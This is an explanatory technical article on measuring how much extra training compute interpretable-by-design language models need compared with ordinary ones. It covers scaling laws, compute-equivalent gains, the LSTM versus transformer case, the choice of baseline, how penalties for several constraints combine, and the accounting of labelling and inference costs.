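# Measuring the capability cost of interpretable AI models in training compute

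## Interpretable-by-design models, training compute and scaling laws

An interpretable-by-design model is an AI model whose developers have constrained its architecture or training so that people can understand its internal computation. These constraints leave it fewer ways of solving a problem than an ordinary network (the *unconstrained baseline*) has, so it may be less capable for the same resources. One way to measure this difference is to compare how much training compute, meaning how many arithmetic operations, each model needs to reach the same capability. If the interpretable model needs ten times as much as the baseline, its *compute penalty* is ten.

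### Why ordinary networks are hard to read

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, called neurons, along connections of varying strength. These strengths are the model's weights, or parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Engineers write the training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions, but they don't write the weights themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, explains that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

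Ordinary neural networks are usually hard to interpret neuron by neuron. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron in such a network connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to do many distinct jobs. Researchers call neurons with many jobs polysemantic. Researchers examining early language networks by hand did find some single neurons that tracked quotation marks or line length.

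The usual explanation is *superposition*. The network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) traces the idea to the discovery of polysemantic neurons, for which it seemed one of the most plausible explanations. It is still a hypothesis, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as an open question whether it is the right way to think about what networks compute. If it is right, a readable network should need more neurons to represent the same concepts, because each concept needs its own.

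### Explaining a finished model, or building a readable one

*Post-hoc interpretability* is the attempt to explain an ordinary model after training. A researcher may train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether some concept is present. Or she may train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A large practical advantage is that neither method changes the model, so its capabilities stay the same.

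It is harder to establish whether the explanations are true of the model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, object that a probe can find information the model never uses, and that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points learn different features. They are from Guide Labs, which develops its own interpretable-by-design model, so they have a stake in the argument. But Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), who have no such model to promote, largely agree in their survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They concede that experiments that directly alter a model's components give better evidence about local mechanisms, though the many small findings are hard to combine into an account of the whole model.

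The same survey distinguishes the approaches by whether the readable parts lie on the path from input to output. In a model that is interpretable by design they do, so changing one of them changes what the model does. A dictionary of features fitted after training is outside that path. A model can meet this criterion without being readable throughout, and Madsen and colleagues state that their guarantee covers particular questions about an output, such as which concepts contributed to it, rather than every neuron.

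The constraint can take different forms. A *weight-sparse model* is a network trained so that nearly all its connection weights are zero. A *concept module* is a layer that routes a model's predictions through a set of concepts, many of which the developers named in advance. A *modular model* divides its computation among separate parts, so that a person can interpret one part without understanding the rest.

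Developers disagree about how large a penalty interpretable designs impose. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) keep only about one weight in 1,000 in their sparsest models, and they call such models extremely inefficient to train and deploy. Madsen and colleagues report that adding a concept module brings a small penalty that does not grow with scale. These findings could both be right, since the two groups impose different constraints and mean different things by "interpretable", but comparing them requires a common unit.

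### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning additions and multiplications, used to train a model. For a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, this is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP by this formula.

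Capability is harder to measure, so people who study training mostly use *loss*. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a long text. It is measured in nats per token, and lower is better. A loss of 2 nats means the model gave the right token a probability of about 14 per cent (e^(−2)), as a geometric average.

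Loss falls with compute along a curve so regular that a short formula, a *scaling law*, fits it well:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−g)

Here L(C) is the loss of a well-proportioned model trained with compute C. E is the *irreducible loss*, which would remain even with unlimited compute because text is partly unpredictable. A is the avoidable loss at one unit of compute, and g sets how quickly further compute removes it. With the invented values E = 1.9, A = 1.6 and g = 0.15, and C in units of 10^18 FLOP, one unit of compute gives a loss of 3.5 nats, 100 units give 2.7 and 10,000 units give 2.3. Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the avoidable loss, so the first increase lowers the loss by 0.8 nats and the second by only 0.4.

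Estimates of E are somewhat uncertain because researchers have to infer it from how the curve flattens. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) subtracts 1.9 nats before fitting its curves, whereas *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) generally leaves E out because its data don't constrain it well.

The formula also assumes that each model's size is well matched to the amount of text it is trained on. The same compute can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. An *IsoFLOP sweep* finds the best balance by training models of different sizes with the same compute budget. If the budget is 6 × 10^18 FLOP, 6 × N × D must equal that number, so a model with 50 million parameters gets 20 billion tokens, one with 200 million gets 5 billion, and one with a billion gets a billion. Each model's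 final loss is then plotted against the logarithm of its size. The points form a U-shaped curve, because the small models lack capacity and the large ones are trained on too little text. The minimum of a parabola fitted to these points gives the best loss for that budget. Repeating the sweep at other budgets gives more of these minimums, which together trace out the scaling law.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of different sizes at each of nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and found a clear minimum in loss at an intermediate size. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended making the model 5.5 times larger but the dataset only 1.8 times larger for a tenfold increase in compute, and the field followed this recommendation by building very large, undertrained models. Hoffmann and colleagues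 attribute the error partly to the earlier team's use of one training schedule for runs of every length. A scaling law can therefore fit its own data well and still lead to poor choices at larger scales, which is a risk when the interpretable models in a comparison are small.

Sweeps help researchers compare designs as well as plan a single run. *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models* (2023) used them to compare two families of language model, and Madsen and colleagues ran them with and without their concept module. Without a sweep for each design, a researcher who happens to pick a badly proportioned interpretable model will blame the design for a mistake in sizing.

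### Compute as a common currency

Judging a machine learning method by the compute it saves goes back to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). The paper's baseline was AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet scored 79.1 per cent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. By 2019, networks could reach the same score with 44 times less compute, which amounts to a halving every 16 months.

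This leads to the notion of *effective compute*. If a new method does with one operation what took the old method 44, each operation spent on the new method counts as 44 of the old ones. OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown did the research, compared this in a post to adjusting dollars for inflation.

The measured reduction in training compute depends considerably on the target accuracy. AlexNet gained only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy in roughly the last third of its training. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if its training had stopped at 78.8 per cent, the measured reduction would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

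Ho and colleagues applied the approach to language models. Using evaluations of more than 200 models published between 2012 and 2023, they estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months (95 per cent confidence interval: roughly 5 to 14 months).

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, applied the same reasoning to single techniques, such as teaching a finished model to use a calculator. They measured the score of a model trained with compute C after it had been given the technique, then estimated the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to get the same score. The ratio C′/C is the *compute-equivalent gain*. A gain of 5 means that the technique improved the score on that benchmark as much as five times the training compute would have. The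 technique may be worth less overall, since a calculator, for example, helps with little besides arithmetic. A compute penalty is the inverse ratio, C/C′, and measures the factor by which a change of method makes training less efficient.

The factor can also change as models grow. When Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older architecture, the transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at one level of loss and 29-fold at a lower one. They therefore treat the gain as a function of compute instead of a single number. There is no obvious reason to expect the penalty from interpretability constraints to be more stable, so a penalty measured on small models may not hold for large ones.

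Measuring an interpretable model's shortfall in training compute is more informative than reporting how many points lower it scores, mainly because the same difference in score matters more in some ranges than in others. Hernandez and Brown give the example of two five-point gains in accuracy. Going from 89 to 94 per cent removes less than half of the errors, while going from 94.99 to 99.99 per cent removes nearly all of them. Similarly, the same gap in loss can represent very different gaps in compute. Under the hypothetical scaling law above, reducing loss from 3.5 to 3.1 nats takes about seven times the compute, while reducing it from 2.7 to 2.3 takes a hundred times.

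A ratio of compute can be converted into money, training time or years of progress in methods. At constant prices, a tenfold penalty raises the cost of a training run from $1 million to $10 million, or makes it last ten times as long on the same machines. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a factor of ten corresponds to a little over two years of progress in methods. The ends of Ho and colleagues' confidence interval give a range from about a year and a half to nearly four years. These conversions are rough, partly because the price of an operation varies between designs. Some designs leave much of a chip's capacity idle, which a count of FLOP doesn't capture.

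For interpretable-by-design models, there are three things to find out: how large the penalty is, at what level of interpretability it applies, and whether it is shrinking. The size of the penalty means nothing without some measure of interpretability, because a developer can make almost any penalty small by loosening the constraint until little of the model is interpretable. The penalty can also grow even if an interpretable design improves every year, because ordinary models keep getting more efficient too.

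## Defining the compute penalty

The compute penalty depends on the target loss and on how interpretable the model has to be. For a target loss ℓ and an interpretability level s, it is

penalty(ℓ, s) = C_interpretable(ℓ, s) / C_unconstrained(ℓ)

The compute penalty is the least training compute needed for a model with an interpretability score of at least s to reach loss ℓ, divided by the least compute needed for an ordinary model to reach the same loss. Any interpretability score can be used to set s, and another measure of capability can replace loss.

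The penalty researchers measure for one design is an upper limit on the penalty at its level of s, since someone may later find a design with the same score that needs less compute. It is an upper limit only if the baseline is close to the best an ordinary model can do. A badly trained baseline makes the denominator too large and the penalty too small. Raising s can never lower the penalty, because every model that scores at least 0.8 is also available to someone who requires only 0.5.

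### The penalty as a compute-equivalent gain

This ratio is the compute-equivalent gain from dropping the interpretability constraint. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function f that compares two ways of training, A and A′. A model trained by method A with compute C performs as well as a model trained by method A′ with compute C/f(C). Let A be the interpretable design and A′ the ordinary one. If the interpretable design needs 5 × 10^20 FLOP to reach a loss that the ordinary one reaches with 10^20, then C is 5 × 10^20 and C/f(C) is 10^20, so f(C) is 5. In general,

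f(C_interpretable) = C_interpretable / C_unconstrained = penalty

The input to f is the interpretable model's compute. Someone who starts from the ordinary model and imposes the constraint gets a gain of 1/5, but at the ordinary model's budget of 10^20 FLOP. If the penalty changes with scale, "a penalty of 5 at 10^20 FLOP" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which model had that budget. Stating the target loss avoids this ambiguity.

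Gundlach and colleagues call the value of f at one budget a multiplier, to distinguish it from the whole function. An experiment with one interpretable model and one baseline gives only a multiplier. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a commentary on their work, points out that one test at any scale would be enough if the gain were known to be constant, but a gain that varies with scale requires tests at many scales.

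### How the penalty changes with scale

Scaling laws show what kinds of variation to expect. Give the unconstrained baseline and the interpretable model a curve each:

L_U(C) = E_U + A_U·C^(−g_U)

L_I(C) = E_I + A_I·C^(−g_I)

Solving each for the compute that reaches loss ℓ gives C = (A/(ℓ − E))^(1/g), so

penalty(ℓ) = [A_I/(ℓ − E_I)]^(1/g_I) / [A_U/(ℓ − E_U)]^(1/g_U)

If the two curves have the same exponent g and the same irreducible loss E, the target loss cancels out and the penalty is (A_I/A_U)^(1/g) at every scale. The invented baseline from before has E = 1.9, A = 1.6 and g = 0.15. An interpretable model that differs only in having A = 2.0 has 25 per cent more avoidable loss at any given compute, and its penalty is 1.25^(1/0.15), or about 4.4. It needs about 450 units of compute to reach 2.7 nats, compared with about 100 for the baseline, and about 46,000 to reach 2.3 nats, compared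 with about 10,000.

The gap in nats, by contrast, shrinks in this example, from 0.4 nats when both models have one unit of compute to 0.1 nats when both have 10,000. A developer who plots the two loss curves will see them converge and may conclude that the penalty for interpretability is disappearing, although the interpretable model still needs 4.4 times the compute to reach the same loss.

If the exponents differ, the penalty changes with scale. With equal irreducible losses, it is

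penalty = (A_I/A_U)^(1/g_I) × C_U^(g_U/g_I − 1)

where C_U is the baseline's compute. Suppose the interpretable model's exponent is 0.12 and the baseline's is 0.15. The power of C_U is then 0.25, so the penalty grows tenfold whenever the baseline's compute grows 10,000-fold. Two designs that perform equally well at one unit of compute differ by a factor of 10 at 10,000 units and by a factor of 100 at 100 million.

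If the interpretable model has the larger exponent, the penalty shrinks as compute grows and the formula eventually puts it below one, which is a reason to be suspicious of small differences in fitted exponents. Madsen and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.060 for ordinary language models and 0.070 for the same architecture with their concept module. If these values are right, each tenfold increase in the baseline's compute cuts the penalty by about 28 per cent. But they suspect that the steeper slope comes partly from their set-up. Their library of concepts is the same size in every model, so it raises the loss most in the smallest models and makes loss appear to fall faster with compute than it does.

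A higher irreducible loss for the interpretable model has a more drastic effect on the penalty. If A is still 1.6 and g is still 0.15 for both models, but E is 1.9 for the baseline and 2.1 for the interpretable model, the penalty is about 2.4 at a loss of 3.5 nats, 6.8 at 2.7 nats, 100 at 2.3 nats and 1,500 at 2.2 nats. At 2.1 nats it is infinite, because the baseline reaches that loss with about a million units of compute and the interpretable model never does. Gundlach and colleagues allow for this by leaving f undefined where a method's performance has levelled off.

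Small experiments can miss such a floor. A researcher who has measured only the penalties of 2.4 and 6.8 could fit them just as well with a slightly smaller exponent. She would then predict a penalty of about 19 at 2.3 nats, where the actual penalty is 100, and about 50 at 2.1 nats, where no amount of compute is enough.

Gundlach and colleagues treat irreducible loss as a property of the text, which should be the same for every model. That seems right for any family of models that can represent ever more complicated patterns as it grows, but a design with a fixed bottleneck can have a higher irreducible loss. If a model has to make every prediction through the same 1,000 concepts, a larger network or more text can't recover information that those concepts leave out. The irreducible loss should fall again if the developers let the set of concepts grow with the model or let some information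 bypass the concepts, though a bypass makes less of the computation readable.

The same distinctions apply to benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models estimated capability as a linear function of the logarithm of training compute. Its main analysis assumes that better algorithms raise the line without changing its slope, and the paper leaves testing this assumption to future work. The horizontal distance between the lines for an interpretable and an ordinary design determines the compute penalty, so the penalty is the same at every score only if the lines are parallel.

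### Converting a gap in loss into compute

Researchers often have only one interpretable model and one ordinary model trained with the same compute. If they know the scaling law for ordinary models, they can convert the difference in loss into a compute penalty. They use the scaling law to find how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the interpretable model's loss, then divide the interpretable model's compute by that amount. This gives the penalty at the interpretable model's loss. To find the penalty at the ordinary model's lower loss, they would have to estimate how the interpretable model would improve with more training.

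With no irreducible term, the penalty is r^(1/g), where r is the interpretable model's loss divided by the baseline's. Madsen and colleagues' exponent, g = 0.060, comes from a fit of this kind. Since 1/0.06 is about 16.7, a loss 1 per cent higher corresponds to 1.01^16.7, or about 1.2 times the compute. A loss 5 per cent higher corresponds to about 2.3 times the compute, and one 10 per cent higher to about 4.9 times.

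Interpretability researchers have used this conversion before. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced part of GPT-4's internal activity with a reconstruction from an autoencoder with 16 million features. The loss rose to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The autoencoder still scored 98.2 per cent on a more common measure, which compares this rise in loss with the rise from setting the same activity to zero. The result isn't strictly a compute penalty, because nobody trained an interpretable GPT-4, but it shows that a fidelity score close to 100 per cent can correspond to a large loss of effective compute.

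The conversion depends on the exponent and, at low losses, even more on the irreducible loss. The table gives the penalty for three gaps in loss under five sets of assumptions. In the last two columns, the exponent of 0.164 gives the curve with an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats the same slope at a loss of 3.0 nats as the curve with an exponent of 0.06 and no irreducible loss.

| Interpretable model's loss is higher by | g = 0.05, E = 0 | g = 0.06, E = 0 | g = 0.07, E = 0 | g = 0.164, E = 1.9, baseline at 3.0 nats | g = 0.164, E = 1.9, baseline at 2.3 nats |
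|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 6.7 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 16 |

An error of 0.01 in the exponent matters little for a 1 per cent gap but a lot for a 10 per cent gap. At 3.0 nats, the two kinds of curve give nearly the same answer because they describe the same range of data, but their answers differ more at lower losses. At 2.3 nats, a 5 per cent gap is 0.115 nats, which is more than a quarter of the 0.4 nats that further training could still remove.

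The exponent and the irreducible loss have to come from the same fit. For a 5 per cent gap at 3.0 nats, combining the exponent of 0.06 with an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats would give a penalty of 8.4, while using 0.164 with no irreducible loss would give 1.3. Both results are wrong by a large factor, and both mistakes are easy to make because authors don't always specify which kind of curve they fitted when they quote an exponent.

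Irreducible loss is hard to estimate from small models. Madsen and colleagues estimated it at 1.86 nats for their ordinary models (90 per cent interval about 1.52 to 1.93) and 1.19 nats for those with the concept module (about 0.49 to 1.59). If irreducible loss is a property of the text, it should be the same for both, so the difference reflects estimation error and is not evidence that the interpretable model will eventually reach a much lower loss.

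Leaving out the irreducible loss term is worse for extrapolation. Madsen and colleagues used their small models to predict the loss of Steerling-8B, their 8-billion-parameter model with a concept module, trained with 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP. A curve with the term predicted a loss of 2.61 nats and one without it predicted about 2.25, while the actual loss was 2.72.

### LSTMs and transformers as a measured case

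Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain that varies with scale by comparing transformers with LSTMs. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries information forward in a fixed-size memory. Nobody designed it to be interpretable, but in this comparison it takes the place of the interpretable model, and the transformer is the baseline.

They trained both architectures on C4, a large collection of web text, and split the text into tokens the same way for both. The transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs about 1.6 to 20.5 million, tiny by current standards. A badly chosen learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, can easily spoil such a comparison, so they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 model widths in short runs. From these they fitted a rule for each architecture that predicts the best rate at any size. The full runs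 used 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, so that every run would reach the best balance between model size and amount of text. Finally, they fitted a scaling law to the lowest loss each architecture reached at each level of compute, assuming an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats for both.

The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The 7.9-fold compute gap between the two designs was measured at a loss of 5.3 nats, which the transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, and the 29-fold gap at a stricter threshold. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the curves to the training budgets of 2017, the year the transformer appeared, and found a gap of about 77-fold. Under the formula for unequal exponents, the LSTM's penalty grows as the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in that compute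 multiplies the penalty by about 2.4.

A researcher who tested both architectures only at 5.3 nats would have concluded that the LSTM was about eight times less efficient. That estimate was fair for very small models but badly wrong for the models people later built.

The measured trend is more reliable than the extrapolation. The curves fit the data closely, and Gundlach and colleagues expect most of the error to come from tuning, data and the assumed irreducible loss. To test the exponents, they changed the gap between them by 25 per cent in either direction and recalculated the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 from all the innovations they studied. Their central estimate was 3,360-fold. The total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when they held the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed and changed only the slope, and from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold when they didn't hold that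 loss fixed. Varying the irreducible loss between 1.6 and 2.2 nats had much less effect, probably because their models' losses were still far above it.

An interpretable model's measured compute penalty depends partly on how well the model has been tuned. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, and they concede that extensive tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's curve, although they did check that a two-layer LSTM performed worse than the one-layer version at every scale. Ordinary transformers have had years of attention from a whole field, while most interpretable designs have had a few months from one team. The measured penalty therefore includes both the effect of the interpretability constraint and the effect of inexperience with the design, and only the second will shrink with practice.

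Not every design change alters the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "retro" transformer, with four post-2017 improvements reversed, and its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093. But changing only how compute is divided between parameters and training text can produce a gain that grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching from Kaplan's recommended proportions to Hoffmann's cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, whereas Forethought notes that the two rules are about equally good at 10^20 FLOP. A mistake in dividing compute can therefore make a penalty grow with scale.

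Records of past models may not show which gains grow with scale. Ho and colleagues estimated the rate of progress from published results, assuming that better methods multiply effective compute by the same factor at every scale. They also tried models in which the scaling exponents could differ or change over time, and these predicted held-out results about as well as their preferred version. The historical data were therefore hardly enough to distinguish gains that stay constant from gains that vary with scale. Controlled runs of both designs at several compute budgets are much more informative.

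It is also unclear why the gains grew. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that Gundlach and colleagues have refuted the assumption of a constant gain, but offers another explanation. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and looking for them. If so, a team that develops an interpretable design on small models will likewise tend to keep the ideas that have a small compute penalty on small models, and these may not be the ones that have a small penalty on larger models.

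### The choice of baseline

The size of a compute penalty depends on the baseline it is measured against. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of increasingly large transformers that use a *mixture of experts*, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many parts. They assume this design doubles training efficiency at any scale. As the models grow, the efficiency of the series improves by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

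At a fixed loss, these factors multiply exactly. If an interpretable model needs three times the compute of an ordinary transformer, and a mixture-of-experts transformer needs half as much as the ordinary one, the interpretable model's penalty relative to the mixture of experts is 6. Developers of interpretable models often have good reason to compare with a plain transformer of similar design, since that isolates the effect of the constraint. But someone who wants to know how much more compute it would take to replace the best available model with an interpretable one needs the larger number.

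The correction may depend on scale. Forethought argues that the twofold estimate for mixtures of experts is too low, and cites two later estimates of the gain, 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP. These estimates differ considerably, but both studies found that the gain increases with compute. A design with a constant penalty relative to plain transformers would then have a penalty relative to mixtures of experts that grows with compute.

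### Why penalties for several constraints don't multiply

A developer might want a model with both sparse weights and a concept module. If the first constraint has a penalty of 10 and the second a penalty of 3, the penalty for the combination may not be their product, 30.

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the effects of ordinary improvements multiply in this way. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version. Reverting to the original form of normalisation, which keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range, raised the compute needed by 87 per cent. Reverting the method of encoding word positions raised it by 44 per cent, and reverting the activation function, the formula each neuron applies to its input, raised it by 17 per cent. Multiplying the separate effects of the four changes in the retro transformer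 gives a predicted factor of 3.55, but the measured factor was 1.33. For the step from the LSTM to the modern transformer, multiplication predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain at 5.3 nats was 7.9-fold.

They suggest that old components work badly in a modern model, much as a Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. A test that replaces one component at a time would therefore exaggerate the importance of each. The size of the discrepancy depends partly on the method of estimation. Fitted scaling curves give factors of 1.33 for the retro transformer and 7.9 for the LSTM, while individual training curves give 2.7 and 5.9. The training-curve figures are much closer to the predicted 3.55 for the retro transformer but even further from the predicted 21.7 for the LSTM.

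The combined penalty for two interpretability constraints can be smaller or larger than the product of their separate penalties. It may be smaller if the constraints overlap. For example, if sparse weights already force a network to keep its concepts apart, adding a concept module may increase the penalty only slightly. But each constraint may also block the way the model compensated for the other, and the combined penalty could then exceed 30. The definition guarantees only a minimum. Any model that satisfies both constraints also satisfies each one separately, so the combined penalty in this example is at least 10, provided that the separate penalties are the lowest achievable. Determining how far it exceeds that minimum requires training the combined model.

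### Whether a constraint can help

One argument that the penalty can never be below one is that an unconstrained developer could also have chosen the interpretable model, so having more freedom shouldn't hurt. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) examines this argument formally. In its setup, a learner chooses the rule with the fewest errors on its training examples, either from a set H of all available rules or from a smaller set H_I of those that somebody has judged interpretable. The best rule in H is at least as accurate as the best rule in H_I, because H contains H_I.

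However, a learner with limited data may not find the best rule. Dziugaite and colleagues divide its error rate on new cases into two parts. *Approximation error* is the error rate of the best rule in the set. *Estimation error* is the additional error that arises because the learner chose its rule using a finite sample and may have fit chance patterns in it. Restricting the set can't reduce approximation error, but it can reduce estimation error, since a smaller set offers fewer ways to fit chance patterns.

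Suppose the best unrestricted rule is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the best interpretable rule 6 per cent. With a thousand examples, estimation might add 4 points to the first error rate and 1 point to the second, making the interpretable rule more accurate, with 7 per cent error against 9. With a million examples, estimation might add only 0.1 points to the first and almost nothing to the second, making the unrestricted rule more accurate, with 5.1 per cent error against about 6. Dziugaite and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why interpretable models are less accurate than opaque ones in some reports, from medicine and elsewhere, but equally or more accurate in other cases.

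Their analysis also gives a rough measure of how much data is enough. The VC dimension of a set of rules is the largest number of examples that the set can label in every possible way. In the standard bound, estimation error shrinks roughly as the square root of the ratio of VC dimension to number of examples. Once the examples far outnumber the VC dimension of the larger set, there is almost no estimation error left for the constraint to remove. Even with less data, the constraint may not reduce estimation error. If the larger set contains an almost perfect rule, its estimation error can shrink as the ratio itself. With 10,000 examples, a set of dimension 100 that contains such a rule has a bound of about 0.01, ignoring constants, while an interpretable set of dimension 25 without one has a bound of about 0.05.

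This theory concerns rules that sort cases into two classes, and it assumes that the judgement of what is interpretable doesn't depend on the training data. Its application to language models is looser. The scaling law that Ho and colleagues start from does have a similar division, with one term for the limited size of the model and another for the limited amount of text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

A constraint would probably increase the term for model size. It could still lower the total loss if it reduced the term for text by more, for instance if knowing some concepts in advance helped the model learn more from each example. Where new text is plentiful, a developer of an ordinary model can also reduce that term by training on more text, which takes more compute. Where text is scarce, the developer can't do this, and an ordinary model trained on a small medical archive, for example, may reach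 a point at which no amount of compute improves it. If an interpretable model can reach a lower loss, the ordinary model would need infinite compute to match it. The penalty at that loss then has an infinite denominator and is effectively zero.

A penalty below one is therefore most plausible when data are scarce for the size of the model and a readable rule fits nearly as well as any other. It can also appear when the comparison is unequal, for example if the interpretable model is trained with concept labels and the baseline is not. In both cases, the penalty can be below one only if "unconstrained" means a particular ordinary way of training. If the term covered every possible way of training, including the interpretable one, the penalty would be at least one by definition, because a developer who cares only about performance could adopt the constraint whenever it saved compute.

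A constraint can also reduce the amount of data needed and still require a great deal of compute. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example from learning theory. Suppose each case has n yes-or-no features, and the correct rule has the form "X or Y or Z", where each of X, Y and Z is a list of conditions that must all hold. A person can read such a rule fairly easily. The same rule can also be written as one long list in which each entry gives three conditions, at least one of which must hold. This form is much harder to read because there are (2n)^3 possible entries, or 8 million if n is 100.

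The two forms classify every case identically, so insisting on the short one adds no approximation error. It also requires fewer examples, because the bound on the number needed grows in proportion to n for the short form and to n^3 for the long one. But a computer can find the long form in a time that grows as a fixed power of n, whereas no known method can do this for the short form, and none exists if RP and NP are different, as is widely assumed. Under that assumption, the compute penalty for the readable short form grows without limit as n increases. The proof concerns the hardest instances of an exact search problem, so it doesn't predict the penalty for a neural network.

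## Choosing which compute and which capability to compare

An interpretable model can have several compute penalties relative to the same baseline, depending on how compute and capability are measured. Suppose the interpretable model needs three times as many operations as the baseline to reach the same loss, but chips carry out its operations at half the speed. Its penalty is 3 in operations and 6 in chip-hours. If it also reasons less well than the baseline at that loss, matching the two models on reasoning tests instead of loss will give a different penalty.

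### Operations, chip-hours and money

Even a calculated operation count depends on which operations it includes. The rule 6 × N × D leaves out some of the operations in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each token to others in the text. Madsen and colleagues include them. Their models read 4,096 tokens at a time, and by their formula these operations add about 32 per cent to the count for a model with 780 million parameters and 13 per cent for one with 5.7 billion. The concept module adds about 14 per cent to the smaller model's total and 4 per cent to the larger one's. Counting these attention operations for only one of two models being compared would therefore cause an error larger than the compute the module adds.

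To get from operations to chip-hours, one needs the *utilisation*, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves:

penalty in chip-hours = penalty in operations × (baseline's utilisation / interpretable model's utilisation)

Pretraining Steerling-8B took 320 A100 chips about 21 days, or 161,000 chip-hours. Each chip averaged roughly 117 trillion operations per second, about 37 per cent of the A100's rated peak of 312 trillion. A weight-sparse model can reach a much lower percentage, because ordinary chips multiply dense blocks of numbers and gain little speed from scattered zeros.

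Operations are the better unit for comparing designs over several years, since new software may improve a design's utilisation without changing the design. Someone deciding today whether to train an interpretable model needs an estimate in chip-hours or money. Money can also include costs other than computation, such as the wages of people who check concept labels, but it varies with prices.

### Labels, experiments and inference

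Counting only the final training run leaves out other compute, some of which is needed mainly for the interpretable model. To label the text for Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues had a language model with 24 billion parameters tag 44 million short passages. They grouped the tags into concepts and trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to assign these concepts to all 1.5 trillion tokens of their corpus. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, a third of what training takes, so assigning the concepts took about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. The tagging took about the same amount if each passage, with its instructions and answer, came to 1,000 tokens. Together, that is about 5 per cent of the compute used to train Steerling-8B.

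Labelling adds proportionally more to the training compute of small models, because labelling a token takes the same compute whatever model later trains on it. Running the 0.6-billion-parameter labeller would add about 17 per cent to the training compute of the 780-million-parameter model, or less if several training runs shared the labels.

The labels also pass on some of what the 24-billion-parameter model learned in training, which took compute too. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), an analysis by a research organisation that tracks computing in AI, raises a similar question about whether a small model's training compute should include that of a larger model that wrote training text for it. Either answer is defensible, but the penalty can differ a lot depending on which is chosen.

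Experiments can use more compute than the final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, which relies on media reports, OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving users. A new interpretable design can need many experiments because some of its settings have no established values.

Steerling-8B shows how saving compute on experiments can lead to extra training later. It is a *diffusion language model*, which learns to fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. Madsen and colleagues used standard values for the familiar settings and tested the new ones on models with about 1.5 billion parameters. Each test used less than half a per cent of the final run's compute. One schedule, which masked more of the text as training went on, looked slightly better in these tests. In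 the full run, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell by about a quarter from its peak, which the team attributed to the heavy masking. They addressed the problem as part of a further training stage of 150 billion tokens, 11 per cent of the total.

Inference, the running of a finished model, often costs more than training over a model's lifetime. If the baseline's developer spends T on training and I on inference, and the interpretable model has penalties p_T and p_I on the two, then

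lifetime penalty = (p_T·T + p_I·I) / (T + I)

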